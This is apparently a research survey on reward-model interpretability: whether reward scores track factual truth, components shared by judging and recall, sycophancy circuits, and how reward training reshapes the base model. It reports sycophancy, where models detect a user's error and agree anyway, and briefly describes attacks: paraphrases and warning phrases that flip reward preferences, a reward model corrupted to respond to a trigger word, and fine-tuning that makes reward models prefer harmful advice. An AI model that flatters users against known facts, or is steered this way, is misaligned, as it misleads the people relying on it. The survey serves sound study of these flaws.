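This search could not have found a feature for factual truth. The two answers in each pair made the same claims, so such a feature should have been equally active on both.

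*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used a broader set of changes that don't alter an answer's main claims. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased both answers until the reward model reversed its preference. Another added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. A third inserted a trigger word into the prompt for a reward model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted to respond to that word.

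Strong reward models were vulnerable to the first two. On TruthfulQA questions, adding the phrases reversed 85% of the preferences that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had got right, and paraphrasing reversed 63%. The paraphrases are better evidence that wording can override whatever the reward model knows, because the phrases change more than style, and a reader might reasonably distrust an answer that carries a warning.

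The researchers trained autoencoders on the reward models' hidden states in layer 12. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier using feature activations distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 94.6% accuracy on a set of safety conversations, compared with 50.9% for one using the hidden states directly. Restoring reversed preferences was harder than detecting paraphrases. Suppressing the 200 features most activated by paraphrasing restored only 29.5% of the reversed preferences in that set. A learned correction based on all the features restored 81.3% of the preferences reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrasing.

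This search was also very unlikely to find a feature that tracks truth. It selected features whose activation rose after a change that preserved the claims, but a truth feature should respond the same way before and after such a change. Some of the stable features might track truth, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does not label them individually.

In the paper's TruthfulQA data, before any changes, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the higher score to the answer labelled as truthful in only 28.4% of pairs. This is weak evidence that the model rewards falsehoods. The truthful answers came from the dataset and two language models wrote the others, so the two groups could differ in style. The researchers also labelled a generated answer as false when its text had low similarity to the reference answers, so a correct answer in unusual wording could be labelled false.

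### A search using true and false answers

Only one of these studies chose features by comparing truthful answers with false ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, built about 2,500 pairs from TruthfulQA. They passed the answers through Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary language model that they left unchanged, and used an existing autoencoder to find the 128 features that were more often active on true answers and the 128 that were more often active on false ones. They then measured how far each hidden state lay along these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the results into a score. These are its accuracies with different inputs:

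| Input to the small network | Accuracy on TruthfulQA pairs |
|---|---|
| Hidden state along the 256 chosen directions | 93.6% |
| Hidden state along random directions | 90.7% |
| Activations of the chosen features | 91.4% |
| Complete hidden state | 93.6% |

The chosen directions hold as much usable information as the full hidden state. But random directions are only 2.9 points worse, so the information does not seem to be confined to a few features. It may be spread thinly over many directions, in which case a search for a single truth feature would fail even in a model that can tell true answers from false ones.

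The high accuracy could have other causes. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so many must have supplied several pairs. If Liu and colleagues split the pairs at random, the same question could appear in both training and test data. Some of the 256 directions may also measure the cautious wording of the true answers. The researchers did not label the features, so both possibilities remain open. Their language model had no reward head until they added the small network, so the experiment can't show what an ordinary reward model's score depends on.

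### How selection and labelling shape the answer

No study here has identified a feature of a trained reward model that tracks whether claims are true. Such features may still exist. Three of the searches would have missed them, and the experimenter's choice of examples can hide them even in a search meant to be general.

Suppose a search ranks features by how much more often they are active on true answers than on false ones, and the true answer is the formatted one in 90% of pairs and the false answer in the other 10%. A formatting feature is then active on 90% of true answers and 10% of false ones, a difference of 80 points. A truth feature that is active on 60% of true answers and 20% of false ones has a difference of only 40 points, so it ranks lower. With equal numbers of all four versions (true and false, each with and without formatting), the formatting feature's difference falls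 to zero and the truth feature's stays at 40 points, so the truth feature ranks higher. Nagilla and colleagues' confusion of good solutions with finished ones shows that other properties need to be balanced too.

Automated labels introduce a second problem. A language model that labels features usually gets a few texts and describes their common theme. True statements about buses, cathedrals and medicines have no common theme, so a feature for truth might get a vague label or a low score for consistency. The labels can also be wrong when a feature has a simple explanation. In SteerRM, one feature was active on the asterisks that mark bold text. GPT-4o-mini described it as relating to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", which is what people often put in bold. In SARM, the same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both the programming feature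 and the general advice feature.

Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's, and the two agreed exactly on more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features. The ratings covered relevance to safety, which a reader can judge from the text, but judging whether a feature follows truth requires knowing which of the texts are true.

An experimenter looking for truth features should therefore use known labels instead of a description. The four-version test supplies these labels, and the experimenter should keep the features whose activation changes when a claim becomes false but hardly changes with the style. The earlier checks for probes and interventions apply to these features too. The information may be spread over many features, so the experimenter should remove them in groups as well as one at a time, and compare the results with those of removing equally active random features.

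## Testing whether judging and recall use the same parts

When a reward model gives a lower score to an answer that names the wrong owner of Beats Music, it may detect the error with the attention heads and MLPs that the policy uses to produce "Apple", or with other components that can only recognise a mismatch. To find out, an experimenter has to disable parts of the network and measure the effect on judging and recall separately. The closest existing experiments did this with LLM judges.

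### Finding the components that a judge uses

Feldhus and colleagues wanted to explain why a model's verdict can change with the format of the question. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers studied five instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model judged five things:

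- whether a sentence is grammatical (the CoLA dataset)
- whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI)
- how similar two sentences are in meaning (STS-B)
- how positive a review is (Yelp)
- how helpful an answer is (RewardBench)

For each task, they built pairs of prompts that had the same number of tokens but opposite correct verdicts, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They summarised the model's rating as its expected value, EV = Σ r·P(r), over the ratings 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the difference in EV:

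contribution ≈ (sender's output on prompt 1 − sender's output on prompt 2) · (gradient of EV at the receiver)

This takes much less computation than patching every connection, of which Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million on the grammar task. But it assumes that the rating responds linearly to each change, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that nonlinear responses in later layers can make such estimates wrong. Feldhus and colleagues therefore checked their estimates by running the model on one prompt while setting the top-ranked connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings. Changing random connections recovered almost none of it.

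The researchers traced every task twice, once with a prompt that asked for a rating and once with a prompt that asked for a category such as "Yes" or "No". Some components appeared in both traces, mainly in the middle and late layers. The researchers call this overlap the Latent Evaluator and argue that it forms the judgement, while the remaining components turn the judgement into a number or a word.

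To test this, they copied the activations of the judging components from a run that gave five stars into a run that would have answered "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of pairs for MultiNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of STS-B pairs but only 5% of RewardBench pairs and under 1% of MultiNLI pairs. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-7B forms a judgement that doesn't depend on format, but the evidence for the other models is mixed.

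A second experiment suggests that the judging components represent something like "this is good", whatever the reason for the verdict. The researchers computed the average difference in activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and added twice that difference while Qwen2.5-7B rated the helpfulness of answers. The average rating rose to 4.99 out of 5.

### Knowledge without the judging components

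Feldhus and colleagues next set the outputs of the judging components to zero and tested the models' remaining knowledge. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs, in three trials. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the judging components, with the random control's average in brackets.

| Model | Judging components removed | Clinical knowledge | True or false claims | Fill-in-the-blank recall |
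|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% → 48% (20%) | 82% → 84% (48%) | 45% → 5% (3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76% → 47% (22%) | 79% → 48% (49%) | 63% → 6% (12%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% → 18% (56%) | 81% → 80% (77%) | 60% → 50% (63%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88% → 85% (63%) | 87% → 81% (75%) | 62% → 54% (54%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79% → 82% (80%) | 83% → 83% (81%) | 59% → 46% (62%) |

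Removing Qwen2.5-7B's judging components lowered its clinical knowledge score by 30 points, while removing random components lowered it by 58. For Gemma-3-12B, removing the judging components had the larger effect, lowering the score by 61 points compared with 23 for random ones. The paper concludes that judging is a separate module in four of the models but shares components with knowledge in Gemma-3-12B.

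The clinical questions offer four options, so a model could fail them because it can no longer choose between answers, even if it still has the facts. The fill-in-the-blank test avoids this problem by using sentences such as "The capital of X is", with no candidate answers to judge. On this test, the two Gemma models scored 13 and 16 points lower without their judging components than without randomly chosen ones. The Qwen models and Llama did not do clearly worse without their judging components than without random ones. Some of Gemma's judging components therefore seem to contribute to recall as well, although removing the judging components reduced the number of correct answers by only about a fifth.

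In Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three judging heads lowered accuracy on clinical knowledge from 79% to 63% but left recall at 60%. The heads may help the model choose between options, while the MLPs may contribute to recall. The paper attributes most of the accuracy lost on multiple-choice questions to the heads, but they account for only 16 of the 61 points lost on clinical knowledge.

### Separate judging components could still use recalled facts

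The 30-point loss cut Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over guessing by more than half, from 53 points to 23, since guessing scores 25% on a four-option test. Removing random components did more damage, leaving the model at or below the level of guessing. The comparison shows that the judging components matter less for knowledge than random ones do, which is much weaker evidence than would be needed to show that judging and recall use separate parts.

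The random control may also do too much damage. Feldhus and colleagues drew its components from anywhere outside the judging set, including the earliest layers, where Geva and colleagues found that MLPs add most of a subject's attributes. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing two random components left clinical knowledge at 63% on average, but the standard deviation over the three trials was 31 points, so the damage evidently depends on which components are drawn. Drawing random components from the same layers as the judging ones would make the control fairer.

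The recall test can't distinguish the hypotheses for two of the models, because Qwen2.5-7B recalled almost nothing after either removal and Llama recalled very little. Llama's results on true or false claims are also uninformative, since both removals left it at about the level of guessing. Qwen2.5-14B is the only model outside the Gemma family with an informative recall result, but its control had a standard deviation of 17 points.

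The knowledge tests set outputs to zero, but the evidence that judging collapsed comes from a different intervention. In the experiment in the paper's appendix, the researchers replaced the judging connections one after another with their values from the opposite prompt. This can carry over the opposite verdict, so accuracy should fall even if the model could have judged without those connections. A clean comparison would apply the same intervention to both abilities. The appendix also leaves out Llama.

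The judging tasks test little factual knowledge. The components that the researchers removed came from the grammar, entailment and similarity tasks, none of which requires knowing facts such as who owns Beats Music. The test with true or false claims is closer to factual judging. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better on that test without its judging components, so it can check claims without the components it uses to rate sentences.

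The same damaged model completed fewer than 5% of the fill-in-the-blank sentences but could still reject false claims. This is a more extreme version of the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between verifying and producing answers. However, the two tests use different facts, and common sense is enough to settle some of the claims. Repeating both tests on the same facts would show whether the model can still recognize facts it can no longer recall.

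Feldhus and colleagues also traced the components that the models use to check claims. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 200 connections for this task included 49% to 64% of the judging components, compared with about 5% by chance. In Gemma-3-12B, they included 78% to 92%. Yet removing the judging components raised accuracy on the claims by only 2.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by only 1 point in Gemma-3-12B. Overlap between two traced sets therefore doesn't by itself show that both tasks need the shared components.

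The most important limitation is that the experiment removes the components used for judging and then measures recall. Suppose early components recall that Apple owns Beats Music, and later ones compare this fact with the answer to produce a verdict. Removing the later components would destroy judging and leave recall intact, even though every verdict depended on recalled facts. To test for that dependence, the experimenter has to remove the components that recall the fact and measure the effect on the verdict.

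None of the five models has a reward head, but one result suggests a link to models that do. The researchers trained a readout of a single direction at one attention head, using only the model's own ratings. On RewardBench, the readout's correlation with human labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across the models, about the same as for the models' written ratings (0.28 to 0.52). A reward head also reads a single direction, so reward training might start from a judgement signal that the language model already has. The study did not train a reward model to test this.

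### Models that detect an error and agree with it

Fein and colleagues' sycophancy experiment did not show whether a user's wrong suggestion disrupts a reward model's comparison with the stored fact or merely outweighs it. Research on ordinary language models somewhat supports the second explanation.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two situations in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one, a user stated a correct or incorrect belief. In the other, the model evaluated true and false statements with no user opinion attached. For each situation, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output at the last token of the prompt differed between the correct and incorrect versions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the top lists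 shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

Pandey then set the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. Agreement with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at evaluating statements only rose from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model registers the error through these heads and that other components can still produce agreement.

However, removing these heads did not lower accuracy on plain statements, so the model must have another way to judge whether a statement is true. The heads may instead carry an error signal to a point in the model where it can counteract the user's opinion. The same test on Qwen3-8B is less useful because its accuracy was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give if half the statements were true. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy went from 68.5% to 67.5%.

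Later training can change the behaviour while leaving most of these heads in place. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B come from the same pretrained weights, but Llama 3.1 agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 3.5%. The two lists shared 57 of 72 heads in Llama 3.1 and 51 of 72 in Llama 3.3. Two reward models could likewise have similar internal error signals even if one sides with the user much more often.

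### One set of heads for several misleading cues

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four cues that point to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with a wrong label. To find attention heads that could reverse the effect, they took each question where a cue had changed a correct answer to a wrong one and replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue.

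In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the outputs of eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%. In the two models where the researchers left out one type of cue when selecting the heads, those heads still restored 60% to 98% of the answers that the omitted cue had changed. One small set of heads therefore accounts for much of what researchers usually treat as separate biases. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

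These heads also exist before any alignment training. Copying their query and output weights from the base model into the aligned model barely changed how often it followed cues. Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format. A reward model built from a similar base could therefore start with this mechanism, even if nothing in its preference data favors agreement with the user.

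The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the correct answer remains elsewhere in the network. The replacement outputs came from runs in which the model had answered correctly, so they may have reintroduced the correct answer as well as removed the cue. Replacing each head's output with its average over many unrelated questions would avoid this. The heads also played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers, which are what most reward models score.

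The same method could answer the question about reward models. An experimenter would find the heads that respond to the user's suggestion, replace their outputs with such averages, and score the answers again. If the correct answer ranked first again, this would indicate that the model had still compared the answers with the fact despite the suggestion. If it did not, the suggestion may have disrupted the comparison or affected the scores through other components.

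### Truth and deference as separate directions

Two tasks can use the same heads without using the same information, because one head can write different vectors in different contexts. Pandey found this with opinions on contested questions, which have no factually right answer. The top heads for these opinions overlapped with those for factual errors, but the directions they wrote were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.14. For false beliefs and false statements, the similarities were 0.43 to 0.81.

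Other studies found less overlap between truth and deference. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) challenged two small models' correct answers with phrases such as "are you sure?" and trained probes to detect when a model would give in. The probes' directions overlapped little with truthfulness directions from earlier work, and the most influential heads attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt. Shifting the heads' activations away from giving in raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy after the challenge from 42.6% to 53.6%, while its accuracy before the challenge rose only from 52.4% to 54.8%. A model can therefore become much more resistant to doubt with little change in its initial answers.

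In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they were only slightly better than chance at detecting answers that the model had changed to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so there is a common direction that the narrower probes missed.

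Pandey reports better transfer in the other direction. Probes trained on agreement with false beliefs detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The results may differ partly because Pandey read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, whereas Ying and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the answer. A model could represent the user's error clearly while reading the prompt and less clearly once it has started to agree.

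Post-training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while pushing them along the direction common to all kinds slightly lowered it.

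Removing a whole head from a reward model could weaken both its fact-checking and its resistance to user suggestions. Experimenters should therefore test recall with neutral prompts and measure the effect of user suggestions separately.

### The direct test

No study published since 2025 appears to have disabled the components that recall facts in a scalar reward model and measured the effect on its scores. The closest studies each omit part of this test. Nadaf patched scalar reward models, but did not choose the components for their role in recall. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answers of mathematical solutions and checks whether the reward moves in the right direction. This tests whether the reward depends on the final answer, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Feldhus and colleagues disabled components,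 but they did so in judges without a reward head, and they chose components used for judging rather than recall.

The test needs a policy and a scalar reward model from the same base model. It should use facts that the policy can recall and for which the reward model already has a clear truth effect, since an effect of zero cannot fall. Each fact needs the usual four versions of an answer.

The experimenter must first decide where in the text to intervene. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives two models the sentence "My dog's name is Pepper" and then asks for the dog's name. The researchers swapped in hidden states from a version with the name Rocky. Swaps at the word "dog" in the question had no effect on the answer, while swaps at the name itself changed it completely in all but the late layers. Models thus read a stated fact from the words that state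 it. In an answer about Beats Music, the owner that the model recalls should be available at "Beats Music", and the owner that the answer claims should be available at "Apple". The experimenter should therefore intervene at "Beats Music", wherever the name occurs. Intervening at "Apple" would remove the truth effect simply by hiding the claim from the model.

The next problem is that a model can often recall a fact in more than one way. Hochman and colleagues found that in the main route, the hidden state at the subject's name usually held enough information after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Backup routes finished much later, at about layers 14 and 18. But when the researchers let either kind of route finish and then overwrote the subject's hidden states with those of a different subject, the models failed to give the correct answer in more than 94%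 of cases.

A first intervention replaces the hidden states at "Beats Music" with those from a text about YouTube Music, which belongs to Google. The two names must have the same number of tokens. If the reward model compares the claim with the owner it recalls, the score should fall for "Apple" and rise for "Google", even though the text still names Beats Music. General damage to the model would not easily explain a higher score for one specific false answer. However, the inserted states also contain the subject's identity, so later layers could look up the owner in a way that the policy does not. The result would therefore be good evidence that judging depends on recall, but weaker evidence that the two use the same parts.

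A second intervention tests for shared parts. Hochman and colleagues' method finds a minimal set of layers sufficient for the policy to process the subject's name. It replaces the states in all the other layers up to that point with those from a different subject. The experimenter then repeats this replacement in the reward model, using the same set of layers. If the truth effect survives with the policy's layers but not with random sets of the same size and depth, those layers are sufficient for recall in both models. To test whether they are also necessary, the experimenter disables the main and backup sets together, adding components until the policy stops recalling the fact, and then disables the same components in the reward model.

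Disabling components can shrink all score differences, so the experimenter should compare relative losses:

L_T = 1 − (truth effect after / truth effect before)

L_S = 1 − (style effect after / style effect before)

The reward model invented earlier has a truth effect of 1.25 and a style effect of 2.25. If disabling the recall components reduces these to 0.25 and 1.80, the truth loss L_T is 80% and the style loss L_S is 20%. If disabling random components from the same layers reduces them to 1.00 and 1.80, both losses are 20%. The selective loss is then (80 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 60 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the recall components matter specifically for truth.

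Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern once the policy has lost the facts:

| Hypothesis | Truth effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|
| The score uses facts that the same components recall | Falls sharply | Mostly holds |
| The score checks facts with other components | Holds | Holds |
| The score does not depend on the facts | Near zero before and after | Holds |
| The intervention damages the network in general | Falls | Falls |

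Several controls make these patterns easier to interpret:

1. Add a second claim about a different subject to each answer. The intervention at "Beats Music" should leave the truth effect of the second claim alone.
2. State the correct owner in the prompt. The reward model can then compare the answer with the prompt and no longer needs to recall the fact, so the truth effect should return. If it doesn't, the intervention has probably damaged the comparison as well.
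3. Check the policy on unrelated tasks, such as rating grammar. If it fails at these too, the intervention is too strong, and the results will have the same problem as the recall scores of Qwen2.5-7B.
4. Ask the policy whether each answer is true, with the same components disabled. If it can still recognise the facts, a surviving truth effect in the reward model probably reflects a difference between recall and recognition that reward training did not create.
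5. Match the true and false answers for probability under the intact base model, because disabling recall also changes how probable the true sentence is.

A truth effect that survives could still come from a backup route that the policy does not need. Tracing recall again in the reward model can help check for one. If disabling the newly found components removes the truth effect, and disabling them in an intact policy also removes recall, the two models share a route that the first search missed. If disabling them removes the truth effect but leaves the policy's recall unaffected, the reward model uses parts of its own.

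## What reward training keeps from the base model

A reward model and a policy can share the parts that recall a fact only if reward training leaves those parts working. The base model's knowledge could survive training intact, or it could remain in the model but no longer affect the score.

### Values that survive the training

The clearest evidence that the base model influences a reward model's scores concerns values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses exhaustive token search, a method that most of the same researchers introduced in 2025. They give a reward model a question and have it score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer, so they know exactly which tokens score highest and lowest.

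In the 2025 study, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how the rankings of ten leading reward models differed. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

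To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "family"). They tested ten reward models with 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The word probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same split, even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

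The researchers then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of these two models, using the same data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a second dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

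Two reward models from other developers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too.

### Why inherited values are not evidence about facts

These results show that pretraining affects the score even after a good deal of preference training. Whether love or freedom is the greatest thing isn't a factual question, though, so the results don't show that factual knowledge affects the score. A reward model can favour one word over another without retrieving a fact or comparing it with a claim.

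The split in word probabilities suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the reward partly follows how probable the base model finds a text. If so, the reward model will inherit the base model's leanings. It will also tend to favour both facts the base model knows and common misconceptions, because the base model finds both probable.

In *Inside-Out*, Gemma 2 9B usually answered a question about the Volvo B58 with "BMW", but rated the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", more likely to be true. A reward model built on Gemma should prefer "BMW" if its score follows the probability of generating each answer, and "Volvo Buses" if it follows the knowledge Gemma shows when judging answers. An experimenter would need many such questions to tell which one the score follows, because a reward model could prefer either answer to a single question for unrelated reasons.

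There is still some reason to expect facts to survive reward training. Preference data rarely cover what the greatest thing ever is, so training does little to change the base model's leaning on that question. Most individual facts are also absent from a set of 80,000 pairs, so training may leave them intact. Their survival would not show that the reward model depends on them when it judges answers.

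### The hidden states move and the reward head barely does

A reward model could learn new preferences by changing its reward head, its hidden states or both. Puri and Prakash (2026) measured which of these changed in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. They took two finished reward models from Skywork's V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer labelled as better. A control used medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better.

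These are the Llama model's results on 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight areas:

| Further training | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Average score gap (sound − harmful) | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6° | 37.1 | 0% |
| Politeness | 4.0° | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | 3.5° | −2.6 | 87.6% |
| Harmful financial advice | 4.0° | −3.6 | 97.6% |

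The angle is between the last token's final hidden states, which the reward head reads. The researchers let the head change during training, but its direction turned by less than half a degree and its length stayed almost the same, so nearly all of the new preference came from the hidden states.

The published averages are enough to check this. Without a constant term, the score is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them. Before the extra training, sound answers averaged 0.992 × 145.2 × 0.209 ≈ 30.1 and harmful ones 0.992 × 144.4 × (−0.049) ≈ −7.0, a gap of 37.1. After training on harmful medical advice, the cosines were about 0.000 for sound answers and 0.018 for harmful ones, giving scores of 0.0 and 2.6. Harmful answers now scored higher, and because the lengths hardly changed, this reversal came from the hidden states' directions.

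An experimenter who compares only the reward heads of two such models could therefore conclude that training had changed almost nothing. The politeness control cut the average score gap by a factor of 12, yet the model still preferred the sound answer in about 90% of pairs. A truth effect could shrink as much with little loss of accuracy, which makes raw truth effects hard to compare before and after training. This is another reason to report how often the true answer scores higher.

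Much of the distinction between sound and harmful advice remained in the hidden states of tokens before the last one. When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, the angle fell only from 28.8° to about 22°. If the same is true of factual errors, this is another reason to probe the false claim itself as well as the last token.

The reward models also kept most of their ability to pick accurate answers. On RewardBench 2's factuality set, the Llama model's score fell from 84.4% to 77.8% after the financial training and to 76.7% after the medical training. The training may have rewarded some factual errors directly, because some of the harmful answers contained false claims, such as that a month's interest on an $11,000 card balance usually exceeds a year of an employer's pension contributions. It is also possible that any narrow training lowers factuality,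 but the published benchmark scores don't include the politeness control.

This experiment altered finished reward models, so its results may not apply to the initial training that turns a language model into a reward model. That training uses far more data, and the head may move more when it starts untrained. The angle between sound and harmful answers was about 19° in the unmodified language models, compared with 28° and 31° in the two reward models, so the original reward training may have increased the separation that the narrow training later reduced.

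### Measuring drift from the base model

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) started from language models. They used the weak-to-strong set-up of Burns and colleagues, with a small reward model labelling preference pairs and a larger model learning from its labels. In their main example, the small model came from Llama 3.2 1B and the larger one from Llama 3.1 8B.

Centred kernel alignment checks whether two networks treat the same texts as similar to each other, and canonical correlation analysis looks for linear combinations of activations that rise and fall together in both. By these two standard measures, the reward models drifted from the base model mainly in the middle and final layers. This pattern is compatible with reward training that leaves the early retrieval of facts alone and alters the later comparison. Drift alone can't establish that, because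 a layer can change a great deal and still carry the same fact.

The researchers also tried to limit the drift. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for the squared distance between the reward model's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the base model. They trained on one preference dataset, HelpSteer3, and tested on it and two others. The table gives the accuracy of the reward scores and of a linear probe trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels:

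| Test set | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, ANCHOR | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 54.4% | 61.2% | 55.1% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 70.3% |

Staying closer to the base model helped on all three datasets, which suggests that ordinary training had damaged something useful in that model. But the strongest penalty, which kept the hidden states closest to the base model, gave worse results than a weaker one. With Qwen models, anchoring lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

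Le and colleagues interpret the probe results as evidence that ANCHOR preserves information about preferences. But the probes were never much more accurate than the reward scores, and were often less accurate, so they give no evidence of information in the model that the scores don't reflect. The untouched base model wasn't probed, so we can't tell how much information training removed. The labels record which answer people preferred, so the probe could become more accurate without getting better at detecting false claims.

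### Explicit and implicit rewards

The way a model computes its reward also affects which parts of the base model's knowledge it can use. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward through its own token probabilities:

r_implicit(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the model training started from, and β is a positive constant. If training doubles an answer's probability and β is 0.1, the answer's reward is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07. An explicit reward is the score a scalar reward model outputs.

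Explicit and implicit reward models can share the base model, the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit rewards generalised less well. This was despite the policy and the judge being the same network, which might seem a better way to use the policy's knowledge. Explicit rewards were more accurate in 52% of comparisons on data like the training set and in over 90% on data from other sources. Across five settings with data from other sources, implicit rewards lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

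Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain the gap by asking how one training pair changes the reward of a different answer. They simplify the problem by keeping the hidden states fixed. For an explicit reward, a small training step changes the other answer's score by

Δr = η g h·(h_c − h_r)

where h is the other answer's hidden state, h_c and h_r are those of the chosen and rejected answers, η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient factor from the Bradley–Terry loss. The words matter only through the hidden states. If "Apple owns Beats Music" and "Beats Music belongs to Apple" have similar hidden states, training on one has a similar effect on the other.

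The corresponding formula for an implicit reward compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers. Matching tokens help carry the reward over to the new answer, but mismatched tokens can reverse the effect, so raising the reward of one sentence can lower that of a paraphrase.

The implicit and explicit rewards differ most when every answer is a single token. In this case, training the implicit reward changes only the output weights for tokens in the training pairs. Two tokens that never appeared in those pairs keep the equal rewards they started with, so accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%. An explicit reward can rank new tokens correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones in a consistent direction. If true and false answers were separated this way, a reward head could apply what it learned from one set of facts to others that share no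 words with them.

The researchers tested the theory by training models to prefer four statements of agreement over four of disagreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only about 2% accurate, meaning they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

They then trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two ordinary datasets, this time updating all the weights:

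| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

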